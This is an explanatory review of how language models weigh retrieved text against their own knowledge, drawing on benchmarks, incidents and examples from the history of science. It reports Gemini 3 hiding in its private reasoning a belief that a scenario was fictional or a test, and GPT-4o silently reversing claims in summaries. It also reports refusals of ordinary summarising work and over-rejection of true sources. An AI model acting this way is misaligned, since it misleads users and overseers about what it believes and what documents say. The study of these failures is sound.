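|---|---|---|
| Competing heads | Weaken the heads that copy from the text | The model goes back to saying that water freezes at 0 degrees |
| Reward for agreement | Train one copy of a model to match its passages and another to give true answers, using the same mixture of true and false passages | Only the first copy repeats claims that it calls false when asked directly |
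| Stipulation | Ask what happens to real water, and not what the passage says | The model rejects the claim nearly every time |
| Misleading confidence | Base the decision to warn the user on the model's confidence before it read the text | The system warns about false texts that it previously let through |

As in the proposed kettle experiment, each model would first have to reject the claim when given no text. The researchers should also include surprising but true texts, such as the shooting report. If a change made the model reject both the false text and the true one, it would only have made the model reject more texts, without improving its ability to tell true from false.

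The most direct experiment would be to strengthen the model's internal signal that a claim is false while it reads. If the model then objected to the claim that water freezes at 100 degrees but still accepted the shooting report, the signal was probably too weak to affect its answers before. If the signal grew stronger and the model still repeated the claim about water, the answer must depend on some other part of the calculation.

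## When do models wrongly reject retrieved text that is true?

Models sometimes reject true text, as well as accepting false text that they have the knowledge to reject. The best-known example of a wrong rejection is from November 2025, when Google's new model Gemini 3 rejected the correct year.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains. A review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, quotes Karpathy's account. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it articles and images from that year, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It also listed the "dead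 giveaways" that supposedly exposed real Wikipedia entries as fakes. Karpathy then realised that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

Gemini 3 had some reason to doubt the articles, because they came from a user who could have invented them and it had no search tool to compare them with the live pages. But it should have needed very little evidence to believe the date. Almost every conversation with a model takes place after its training cutoff, so it should have started out nearly certain that 2024 was over. It also treated small oddities in the pictures as proof of forgery, although a close look will turn up oddities in genuine pictures too.

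This is one user's memory of one conversation. Karpathy thinks he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the conversation. If those instructions gave an old date, the model had a reason to prefer it. The model rejected pages from the user and then accepted similar ones it found itself, but turning on the search tool may also have changed its instructions.

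Other users had similar trouble. In a forum thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, people reported that the previous model gave the right date on Google's consumer website but not in its tool for developers. One person replied that the model on the website can look up the date. Another user got the model to accept that the messages came from 2025, but its responses still treated April 2024 as its own present.

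### Disbelief that the user never sees

*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* also describes a less visible form of the problem, found by Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. She asked Gemini 3 to edit her articles. The model's instructions included the correct date, but its written reasoning treated the whole thing as "a purely fictional scenario", partly on the grounds that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not exist. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions with no sign of this reasoning.

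Blair also reports that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 percent. She speculates that Google trained it too heavily on tasks that resemble tests, so it came to expect a test everywhere. That would explain why evidence had so little effect. Someone writing a test can easily invent an article about 2025. If the model assigns the same probability to seeing the article whether or not its contents are true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the article is not evidence either way. Another user found that Gemini 3 doubted even its own web search results, so a search tool does not always help.

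The controlled study *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also found that models often leave their doubts out of the answer. Every prompt contained a conflict between a document and the model's background knowledge, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

### Real news that chatbots denied

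On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked about it a few hours later, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

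Wired blamed the wrong answer on ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, which for that version was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT had not searched.

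In that case, ChatGPT had no retrieved text to reject, but like Gemini 3, it treated an event missing from its training data as one that had not happened. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud" and so received less computing power. This is more worrying, because a system that works this way does the least checking on the most surprising claims, which are often the ones where a search would be most useful.

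### How often models reject what is true

The best measurements of both errors come from a test of citations. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, gave models the authors, title, year and place of publication of real and fabricated scientific papers, and asked which were fabricated. The models had no search tool in the main test. The papers in the first set date mostly from 2021 to 2023, and those in the second from 2024 and 2025:

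| Model | Older real papers rejected | Older fakes accepted | Newer real papers rejected | Newer fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 16.3% | 75.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 38.6% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 52.4% | 25.0% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 21.9% | 12.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 7.3% | 28.4% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally good at telling real older papers from fake ones. Both accepted real papers at a rate 42.6 percentage points higher than fakes. But GPT-5.1 mostly made dogmatic errors (rejecting real papers), while Gemini mostly made credulous ones (accepting fakes). On the newer papers, GPT-5.1's difference fell to 19.9 points. It caught nearly all the fakes, but only because it rejected most papers. It rejected 99.3 percent of the real papers from 2025.

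GPT-5.4, whose training data end about eleven months later, rejected 56.8 percent of the same 2025 papers. It also rejected 28 percent of the real papers from 2024 and earlier, which predate its cutoff, so missing training data cannot fully explain the rejections.

The Claude models may have done well because they had seen the newer papers in training. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the titles and years of 150 real newer papers and asked who wrote them. Opus had earlier accepted 84 percent of the papers it could not recall, which suggests that it does not treat everything unfamiliar as fake. The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between models. Rewording the prompt changed a model's wrongful rejection rate by 10 to 37 points, and with the same prompt, Opus rejected 7.2 percent of the older papers in May but 15.4 percent in September.

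When fakes are rare, even a low rate of wrongful rejection can mean that most flagged citations are real. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recent citations are fake, a proportion that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. At the rates in the table, Opus 4.7 would flag about 14 fakes and 72 real papers, so about one in six flagged citations would be fake. GPT-5.1 would flag about 19 fakes and 744 real papers, or about one fake in every 40 flagged citations.

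Letting the models search made them more likely to reject real papers. With a tool for looking up citations, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent of the older fakes, up from 78 percent without it, but it also rejected 43 percent of the real papers, up from 13 percent. The models tended to reject a paper when a single database had no record of it, although every database omits many real papers and new papers can take months to appear.

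*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that models generally treated missing evidence as disproof, and were too sceptical of unusual events that had really happened. A failed search is evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. This condition was met for one video in the study, which claimed that an asteroid had hit the moon. A model searched for reports and found none, and it was right to reject the video because news sites everywhere would have covered such an impact.

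Some models also reject true news because of its subject. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge real articles without looking anything up. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling articles fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for celebrity news than for political or crime news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the celebrity stories in a more serious style had little consistent effect, so style was probably not the main cause. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Such claims can be true and important. For example, the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

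### The same model can be credulous and dogmatic

A model's behaviour in one task is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. GPT-5.1 rejected nearly every real paper from 2025 in the citation test. In *FutureBench* (2026), it answered questions about events after its cutoff from passages containing planted errors, and it adopted more than 91 percent of the false answers. The citation test asked it to look for fakes, whereas *FutureBench* supplied the passages for it to answer from. This use of the text may explain why models in ClashEval, which also had to answer from a page, seldom kept a wrong answer when the page was right.

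Journalists' tests of how readily AI models accept false claims also gave mixed results in August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models repeated false claims circulating online, sometimes after the charity had published corrections.

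Models can also reject a true text because of something said earlier in the conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave it passages containing the right answer. When the wrong answer appeared before the passages as the model's own earlier reply, the accuracy of Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open-weight model, fell by 16.1 percentage points. When a user instead insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the cases where the user's insistence stopped gpt-oss from answering correctly, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the error.

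The passages were identical with and without the wrong answer, so the conversation must have caused the difference. The model may be agreeing with the user when the user insists on the wrong answer, and it seems to be sticking to what it said before when the wrong answer is its own. Gemini 3 may also have been sticking to its earlier answers, since it had already denied the date several times when Karpathy showed it more articles.

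A model's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it accepts a correction. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that were only moderately confident in an answer were very sensitive to contrary advice, but above a certain level of confidence they "abruptly become resistant". Such a model could be almost impossible to correct when it is confident in the wrong name for a president, even if it is easily misled about a drug dose it is less sure of.

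### What happens when developers strengthen background knowledge

Developers can try to make a model repeat fewer falsehoods by making it rely more on what it has learned. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of doing this on two versions of Llama 2, none of which teaches the model new facts. Some methods compare the word probabilities of a stronger and a weaker model, or of different layers of one model, and favour words that are more probable under the stronger one. Others shift the model's internal activity in a direction associated with true statements.

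Bi and colleagues measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. They measured context faithfulness, which means answering as the supplied text says, by giving the model altered facts and asking questions that depended on them. In one example, the text says that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. Lee's wife was American, so a faithful model answers "German". These are the results for the smaller Llama 2:

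| Method | Correct on TruthfulQA | Followed the altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 26.5% |

TruthX raised factual accuracy the most, by 16.6 percentage points, but lowered faithfulness by 56 points, a fall of 67.9 percent from the original score. The paper's abstract, however, gives the largest fall as 69.7 percent. DoLa and ITI lowered faithfulness without raising accuracy on this measure. DoLa did improve the score on another TruthfulQA measure, which is based on the probabilities of all the right and wrong options.

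The faithfulness test used only false texts, so the results do not show whether these methods would also make a model reject more true texts. A model was marked wrong for replying that Americans mainly speak English, not German, although a user would usually want that correction.

Both versions of Llama 2 date from 2023, and newer models may not face the same trade-off. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models wrote short texts from data about Czech and Slovak places and people. When the data were false, the texts were only 0.05 points less faithful to them on a scale from 1 to 5. But writing up data is an easier test of faithfulness than answering a question, because the model isn't asked what is true.

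### Meteorites and faster-than-light neutrinos

The rule of rejecting a text only when it describes something physically impossible is hard to apply, as two episodes from the history of science show.

According to a popular story, the French Academy of Sciences declared in the eighteenth century that stones cannot fall from the sky because there are no stones in the sky. Many retellings attribute the line to the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, but nobody has traced it to his writings. He and two colleagues did analyse a stone that villagers at Lucé had reported falling in 1768. They concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary sandstone containing iron and sulphur.

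Scholars doubted that stones fell from the sky, although no law of nature ruled it out. They doubted it because nobody knew where the stones could come from, many followers of Newton thought the space between the planets was empty, and the reports came mixed with folklore about thunderbolts. Like Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe accounts of frost because he had never seen it, they assumed that what they had not experienced did not happen.

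Ursula Marvin, a geologist who studied the history of the subject, showed that opinion had begun to shift before the 1803 fall of stones at L'Aigle in Normandy, which the popular version credits with changing everyone's mind. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni compared old reports of fireballs and falling stones, and argued that they agreed too well to be inventions. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard found that stones from falls in several countries resembled one another and contained nickel, unlike the rocks around them. When some 3,000 stones fell at L'Aigle the next year, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated by questioning witnesses who had little in common, and established that nobody had seen such stones in the district before. Biot thought they might come from volcanoes on the moon, so scientists accepted the falls before they agreed on an explanation.

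People who doubted the 2011 report of faster-than-light neutrinos were right. A team called OPERA reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy, 730 kilometres away, had apparently arrived 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team could not explain the measurement and asked others to look for the mistake, but in the popular version of the story, physicists announced that Einstein had been wrong.

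Physicists had good evidence against this besides the theory of relativity. In 1987 they had detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, within hours of its light. Going as much faster than light as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to go, a fraction of about 0.000025, they would have arrived roughly four years early:

168,000 years × 0.000025 = 4.2 years

The comparison was not decisive because the star's neutrinos had much less energy. But within months OPERA found the badly connected cable and a second fault in a clock, and another detector in the same laboratory measured no speed above that of light.

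The rule would have given the right answer about the neutrinos. It would also have allowed meteorites, but only if the reader knew that no law forbade them. A reader who makes the scholars' mistake will feel just as sure as one who is applying a real law, so it is safer to ask how the belief has been tested. Relativity had survived a century of precise experiments by people trying to find a flaw in it, while hardly anyone had tested whether there were small stones in space.

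A page can also accurately report a false result. A news story from September 2011 could correctly say that OPERA had measured neutrinos arriving earlier than light would have, even though the neutrinos had not traveled faster than light. A model that rejected the whole page would wrongly reject the true claim that OPERA had made this measurement.

### Stable laws and changing facts

A more promising rule is for a model to trust its own knowledge about laws of nature and the retrieved text about the current state of the world. This rule handles both example documents, because the freezing point of water does not change but a company's chief executive can. Under it, Gemini 3 would also not have disputed the date.

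To use this rule, a model has to identify which of its beliefs can go out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that one possible sign is that the model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. They should vary if a fact has changed over time or people dispute it, because the training data should contain several versions. This could work for the name of a prime minister, but not for something that changed for the first time after the cutoff, because the training data would contain only the old version.

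The model also has to recognise when a text may be newer than its training data. In the citation test, Kim and colleagues reminded four models that they had a cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" about papers that might be newer or that they could not recall:

| Model | "Uncertain" about newer papers | "Uncertain" about older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 52.7% |
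| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.2% | 0.7% |

When the models were allowed to decline to judge a paper, Sonnet came closest to declining only when its judgment was likely to be unreliable. Qwen declined almost every time. Gemini seldom declined on newer papers and still rejected 47 percent of the real ones it judged.

A model that yields to retrieved text about current facts can also be misled by old pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of 12 models, found that an outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it gets right without the document. The paper by Bi and colleagues opens with an example in which a model is supposed to learn from a supplied text that Joe Biden "currently serves" as president, and is marked wrong if it answers Donald Trump. By the time the paper appeared in 2025, Trump was president again. A text about the present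 should outweigh background knowledge only if it is newer than what the model learned, so a page without a date deserves less trust.

The rule is hardest to apply to reports that seem to be about both a law and a recent event. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an alloy of aluminium and manganese whose atoms produced a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could do this, because a pattern that repeats at regular intervals can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth or a tenth. Regular pentagons, for example, leave gaps when laid side by side. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, never accepted the discovery, but Shechtman won a Nobel prize for it in 2011. The proof was correct but did not apply to the alloy, because its atoms are arranged in an orderly way that never repeats.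 A model that retrieves such a report should continue to accept the proof and check whether the material satisfies the proof's assumptions.

Sporting records are usually facts that change over time, but a model also has to check the conditions under which a result was achieved. In October 2019 the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 40 seconds. The official record remained 2 hours, 1 minute and 39 seconds, because teams of pacemakers had taken turns to help him. A model that relied only on the official record might wrongly reject a true report of the run. It should still reject a report of a 100-metre sprint in under a second, regardless of the report's date.

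A proved theorem stays true, but much of what a model has learned about mathematics is what experts expect rather than what they have proved. Until 1969, the usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices took eight multiplications. Volker Strassen set out to show that no method could use fewer, but found one that uses seven. A model that had learned the expert opinion of 1968 would have had no theorem that contradicted his claim, and it could have confirmed the method with a page of algebra. The claim that nobody has solved a problem can also become outdated, so a model should give it up as readily as it would the name of a company's chief executive.

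## When should a model answer from an impossible text anyway?

A model can be right to answer from a text it recognises as false, because people don't always ask about a text to learn what is true. A historian may want a summary of a discredited theory, and a teacher may want to check whether pupils have read a passage carefully.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, had a language model write a passage that supports a false explanation of why a tree branch floats on water, namely that wood is magnetic. It cites centuries of observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. In reality, branches float because wood is less dense than water, and an ordinary magnet doesn't attract wood. A user could make at least five requests about this passage:

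| Request | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Summarise the passage | It claims that wood is magnetic and that this makes branches float |
| Translate it into French | A French text that makes the same claim |
| According to the passage, why does a branch float? | Because wood is magnetic |
| Continue it as a story | More about a world where magnets attract wood |
| Will a magnet pick up this plank? | No, unless the plank has nails or other iron in it |

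Only the last question is about real wood, so it is the only one where a model would be too trusting if it followed the passage. If the model corrected the claim in its translation, the reader wouldn't find out what the original said. It could still add a warning, especially to the summary, whose readers may never see the passage. But the warning should be separate, like a translator's note, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the document.

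### A test that marks the true answer wrong

In the third request, the words "according to the passage" make it clear that the user wants the passage's explanation. Without them, the user might want either that or the real explanation.

FaithEval treats such questions as questions about the passage. Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions written for schools, randomly picked a wrong option for each, and had GPT-4o invent several paragraphs of evidence for it. One of their examples of a false claim is the one in the water text, that water freezes at 100 degrees. They told 18 models, the newest from 2024, to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model scored a point only for the false answer.

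Without the passages, GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly. With them, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5 percent of the time, while people did so 95 percent of the time on a sample. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the scores model by model. Here are GPT-4o and six others, with their rank on the science questions alone:

| Model | Rank without the passages (of 18) | Gave the passage's false answer |
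|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 55.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 8 | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 73.8% |

Models that ranked higher on science knowledge tended to rank lower on following the passages. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.44 across all 18 models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both. Many of the answers that lowered GPT-4o's score would be correct on a science exam. For instance, a model would lose a point in FaithEval for ignoring the passage about wood and choosing the real explanation.

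Somewhat newer models do not score much higher. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 52.0 percent for OpenAI's o1, 60.1 for DeepSeek R1, and 45.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 57.0 when Claude reasoned at length first. These scores may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones, because Llama 3 8B scored 52.0 percent in these tests and 66.5 in the original study.

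The fall in GPT-4o's score also has more than one possible cause. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests of this kind because their true and invented versions often differ in difficulty as well as truth. FaithEval compares a question on its own with the same question plus several paragraphs, some of them irrelevant. Without a set of true passages for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from having more text to read.

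### Who decides what the question means

Ming and colleagues argue that users lose trust in a system whose answers depart from its documents, and that such answers can do serious harm in medicine, finance and law. This argument is convincing when the document settles the question. A tenant who asks how much notice a lease requires wants the number in that lease, even if the model has learned that most leases have a different one. School science makes a convenient test because the true answers are well known, so readers can usually tell from an answer whether the model used the passage. But the argument is less convincing there, because a passage can't settle a physical fact such as whether wood is magnetic.

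*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates consistency with a document from truth. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place "according to the doc". The paper classes the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, although it is true. It also notes that when a document contradicts a well-known fact, developers have to decide whether following instructions or being accurate matters more for their product.

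Real users seldom say whether they want the answer in the text or the true one. In a product that searches the web, the developer writes the instructions, and the user asks why branches float, often without seeing the page that the search returned. An instruction to use only the supplied information is a sensible way to stop a model from inventing things when the documents lack an answer, but a developer who includes it doesn't necessarily want the model to tell users that wood is magnetic.

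Later work has dealt with this ambiguity in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) prompts the model to follow the passage "even if it appears incorrect or implausible", so the task is clear. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing safety and security, includes the false passages, so a model scores higher if it answers that wood is magnetic. *Thomson* (2026) uses only the other two parts of FaithEval, in which the documents lack the answer or contradict one another. Those parts fit legal work well, and a model can pass them without endorsing a falsehood.

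### Reporting a false document as written

When a user asks for a summary, there is much less doubt about what they want. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report documents they disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presented as the findings of a large study. The documents in each pair are identical except for the central claim, which agrees with what models believe in one version (the Earth orbits the Sun) and contradicts it in the other (the Sun orbits the Earth). This keeps the two versions equally difficult.

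Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0 percent of the agreeable documents in one sentence, but only 66.7 percent of the others. GPT-4o's figures were 99.1 and 78.6 percent. Claude refused to summarise 46.6 percent of the documents that contained social stereotypes or misinformation about health or science. GPT-4o refused very few of these, but in 14.5 percent of cases it reversed the claim without telling the reader. For the passage about wood, this would mean writing that researchers had found that wood is not magnetic. Reversing a claim is worse than refusing, because it misleads the reader about what the document claims.

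Some of Claude's failures are more defensible. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it has a clearly separate disclaimer, but not if the model follows it with a correction beginning "However". Claude added such a correction to 23.4 percent of its summaries of documents with false mathematics or ordinary factual errors. Many readers would find those summaries accurate and honest.

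Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where a model is asked to report what a source says. They agree that a model should intervene when somebody asks whether to drink bleach. They did not test translation, where a silent correction would be especially hard to notice because many readers can't check the original.

### Reasoning from a false premise

A model that continues the passage as fiction has to change one fact, work out its consequences and keep everything else the same. If magnets attracted wood, a compass might be useless on a wooden ship, but rain would still fall and sailors would still need to eat.

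Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability. They illustrate it with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would stand in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside what it knows about the location of Paris but still use its knowledge that the tower is there. In the main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 received a premise and then had to judge whether one event causes another, so guessing would give 50 percent:

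| Premise | Question | Accuracy on questions of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive rain causes flooding (agrees with knowledge) | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables (adds to knowledge) | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Excessive rain makes deserts expand (contradicts knowledge) | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |

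The models did well when the premise had nothing to do with the question. Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90 percent when the premise added something new, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted the model's existing knowledge.

Some of these questions have debatable answers, which may partly explain the low scores. A reader could accept that rain makes deserts expand in this scenario and still doubt that it helps cacti, because too much water rots their roots. The low scores also don't show that models write bad fiction, since a novelist can choose which consequences to mention. The weakness matters more when a user wants to know what follows from a hypothetical change, such as a new tax rule or a different bridge design.

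### Asking what the narrator believes

A small change in the question can remove much of the conflict. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented each passage as a statement by a man called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that people often answer factual questions from memory, but have to listen to someone to learn what that person thinks.

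They tested this on passages in which they had replaced the correct name with a wrong one, using only questions that the model could answer correctly without a passage. They then measured how often it kept its old answer, out of all the cases in which it gave either the old answer or the passage's:

| How the researchers asked | GPT-3.5 kept its old answer | Llama 2 7B kept its old answer |
|---|---|---|
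| Plain question | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| "In Bob's opinion", with an instruction to read the passage | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| The same, with worked examples that used false passages | 3.0% | 5.2% |

Worked examples with true passages had the opposite effect. With the plain question, they raised GPT-3.5's share of old answers from 35.2 to 53.3 percent. The passages in these examples never contradicted real facts, so the model may have learned from them that it could rely on its own knowledge.

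Asking what the narrator thinks works partly because that question has a different correct answer from a question about the world. If Bob says that wood is magnetic, a model can report that wood is magnetic in Bob's opinion without accepting anything false. This suits the summary and the reading test. It would be dangerous for a developer to turn every user's question into one about Bob and present the answer as fact, because someone who asked about a real plank would get Bob's opinion without knowing it.

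Attributing the answer to the narrator avoids this. *Know Or Not* (2025) adapts the method by instructing the model to describe what the person "would say or believe" and to cite the relevant statement. This shows the reader that the answer reports somebody's view.

### Giving the text's answer and objecting to it

A model can also report what the document claims, say that this conflicts with established knowledge, and explain why. Asked about the plank, it might answer, "No. The page I found claims that magnets attract wood, but wood contains almost no iron or other strongly magnetic material." This corrects the error and tells the user that the search returned a bad page.

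Some models give a text's value and object to it without being asked. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced correct values, mostly dates, in retrieved passages with false ones. In 25.7 percent of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the passage's value and its own, and objected to the source. The three smallest models in the same family never did this, and the 7-billion-parameter version did it once.

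Readers can misunderstand an answer that follows a passage while objecting to it. Three people judged whether 120 answers from the 14B model came from the passages or from its memory. The majority disagreed with the researchers' automatic label on 20 answers. In 15 of these, the model had followed the passage under protest, but the majority thought the answer came from memory. An answer that contains two values should therefore make clear where each one came from.

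The explanation is useful because some conflicts count more heavily against a text than others. For the water text, the model can point out that anyone with a freezer and a thermometer can disprove the claim. For the shooting report, a model with an old cutoff can only say that Brian Thompson was still chief executive in its training data. That is a reason to check the report's date, but it would be misleading to call it a conflict with established knowledge. Readers who see the model's reason can tell these cases apart, though a confident reason can still be wrong. Gemini 3, for example, gave supposed proofs that real articles from 2025 were fakes.

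This kind of answer helps most when the user wants to know about the world, didn't choose the document and might act on the answer. The model should then give the true answer first, since some people read only the first sentence. If it doesn't know which answer is right, it should recommend a way to find out. For example, if it gives a nurse two possible doses, one ten times the other, it should add that the nurse can check the manufacturer's label to find out which is correct.

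In other tasks, pointing out the impossibility is a nuisance. A historian summarising fifty old papers on phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, needs only one note at the beginning saying that it doesn't exist. Software that copies dates from documents into a database may fail if the date field contains commentary, so the developer should provide a separate field for warnings. Novelists rarely want a model to correct the magic in their stories. People who often see warnings on harmless answers may also stop reading warnings.

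### Records that no outsider could check

Many companies use retrieval to answer questions from their own files. Suppose a stock record lists 4,120 pallets in a warehouse. The model has learned nothing about this warehouse, so there is no knowledge conflict. It should give the number and cite the record. A warning that it couldn't verify the number would give employees no useful information, because the same warning would apply to every answer from the files.

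Strange records need more care, because an outsider may not know the company's conventions. A warehouse can't contain minus 40 pallets, but some stock systems use a negative number to show that customers have ordered more than is available. A model could report the number and mention that it may represent unfilled orders, rather than dogmatically calling the record an error.

Some entries are impossible under any convention. Suppose a vaccine freezer's log records a temperature of −300 °C at 3 a.m. Nobody outside the company can check the log, but the reading must be wrong because nothing can be colder than absolute zero (−273.15 °C). If an auditor asks what temperature was logged at that time, the model should answer −300 °C and point out that the reading is impossible. If a pharmacist asks whether the vaccines stayed cold enough, the model should not say yes just because −300 is below the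 limit. The sensor may have failed, or someone may have left out the decimal point in −30.0, so the pharmacist needs another temperature record before using the vaccines.

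## Which instructions, training methods and system designs reduce both errors?

When a user wants to know what is true, as the pharmacist does, a developer can try to reduce both errors by changing the model's instructions, its training or the system around it. Almost any change that makes a model more likely to reject retrieved texts will improve its results on false ones, so a change should also be judged by whether the model still accepts true ones.

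### Telling a model to verify

The obvious instruction is to check a text before relying on it. *FutureBench* tested this with 3,629 questions about news events. Of these, 1,827 are about events before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models that answered them, and 1,802 are about events after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three short news passages for each question: one supporting the right answer, one asserting a false answer, and one containing no answer. The models also answered without a passage, to show what they already knew.

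The ordinary prompt told a model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed. The verifying prompt told it to check whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain. A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and gave the model's own knowledge precedence. These are the results for the older events:

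| Model | False answers adopted: ordinary prompt | Verifying prompt | Warning | Correct with a true passage: ordinary prompt | Verifying prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

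The figures for the warning are weighted averages over the questions that each model could and could not answer without a passage.

Every model did worse on both true and false passages when told to verify. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages was 50 percentage points higher than its rate of adopting false answers with the ordinary prompt, but 12 points lower than that rate with the verifying prompt.

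This is partly because a well-written false article is relevant, sufficient and consistent with itself, so it passes all the checks. The model then has instructions to answer from it. For example, one question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The passage provided falsely named Julian Castro. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini still gave the right answer, Xavier Becerra, but with the verifying prompt it answered Castro.

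On true passages the models mostly abstained, and abstentions account for 97.5 percent of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, because an automatic check confirmed only that each true passage contained the right answer, and a passage can contain a name without clearly supporting it as the answer.

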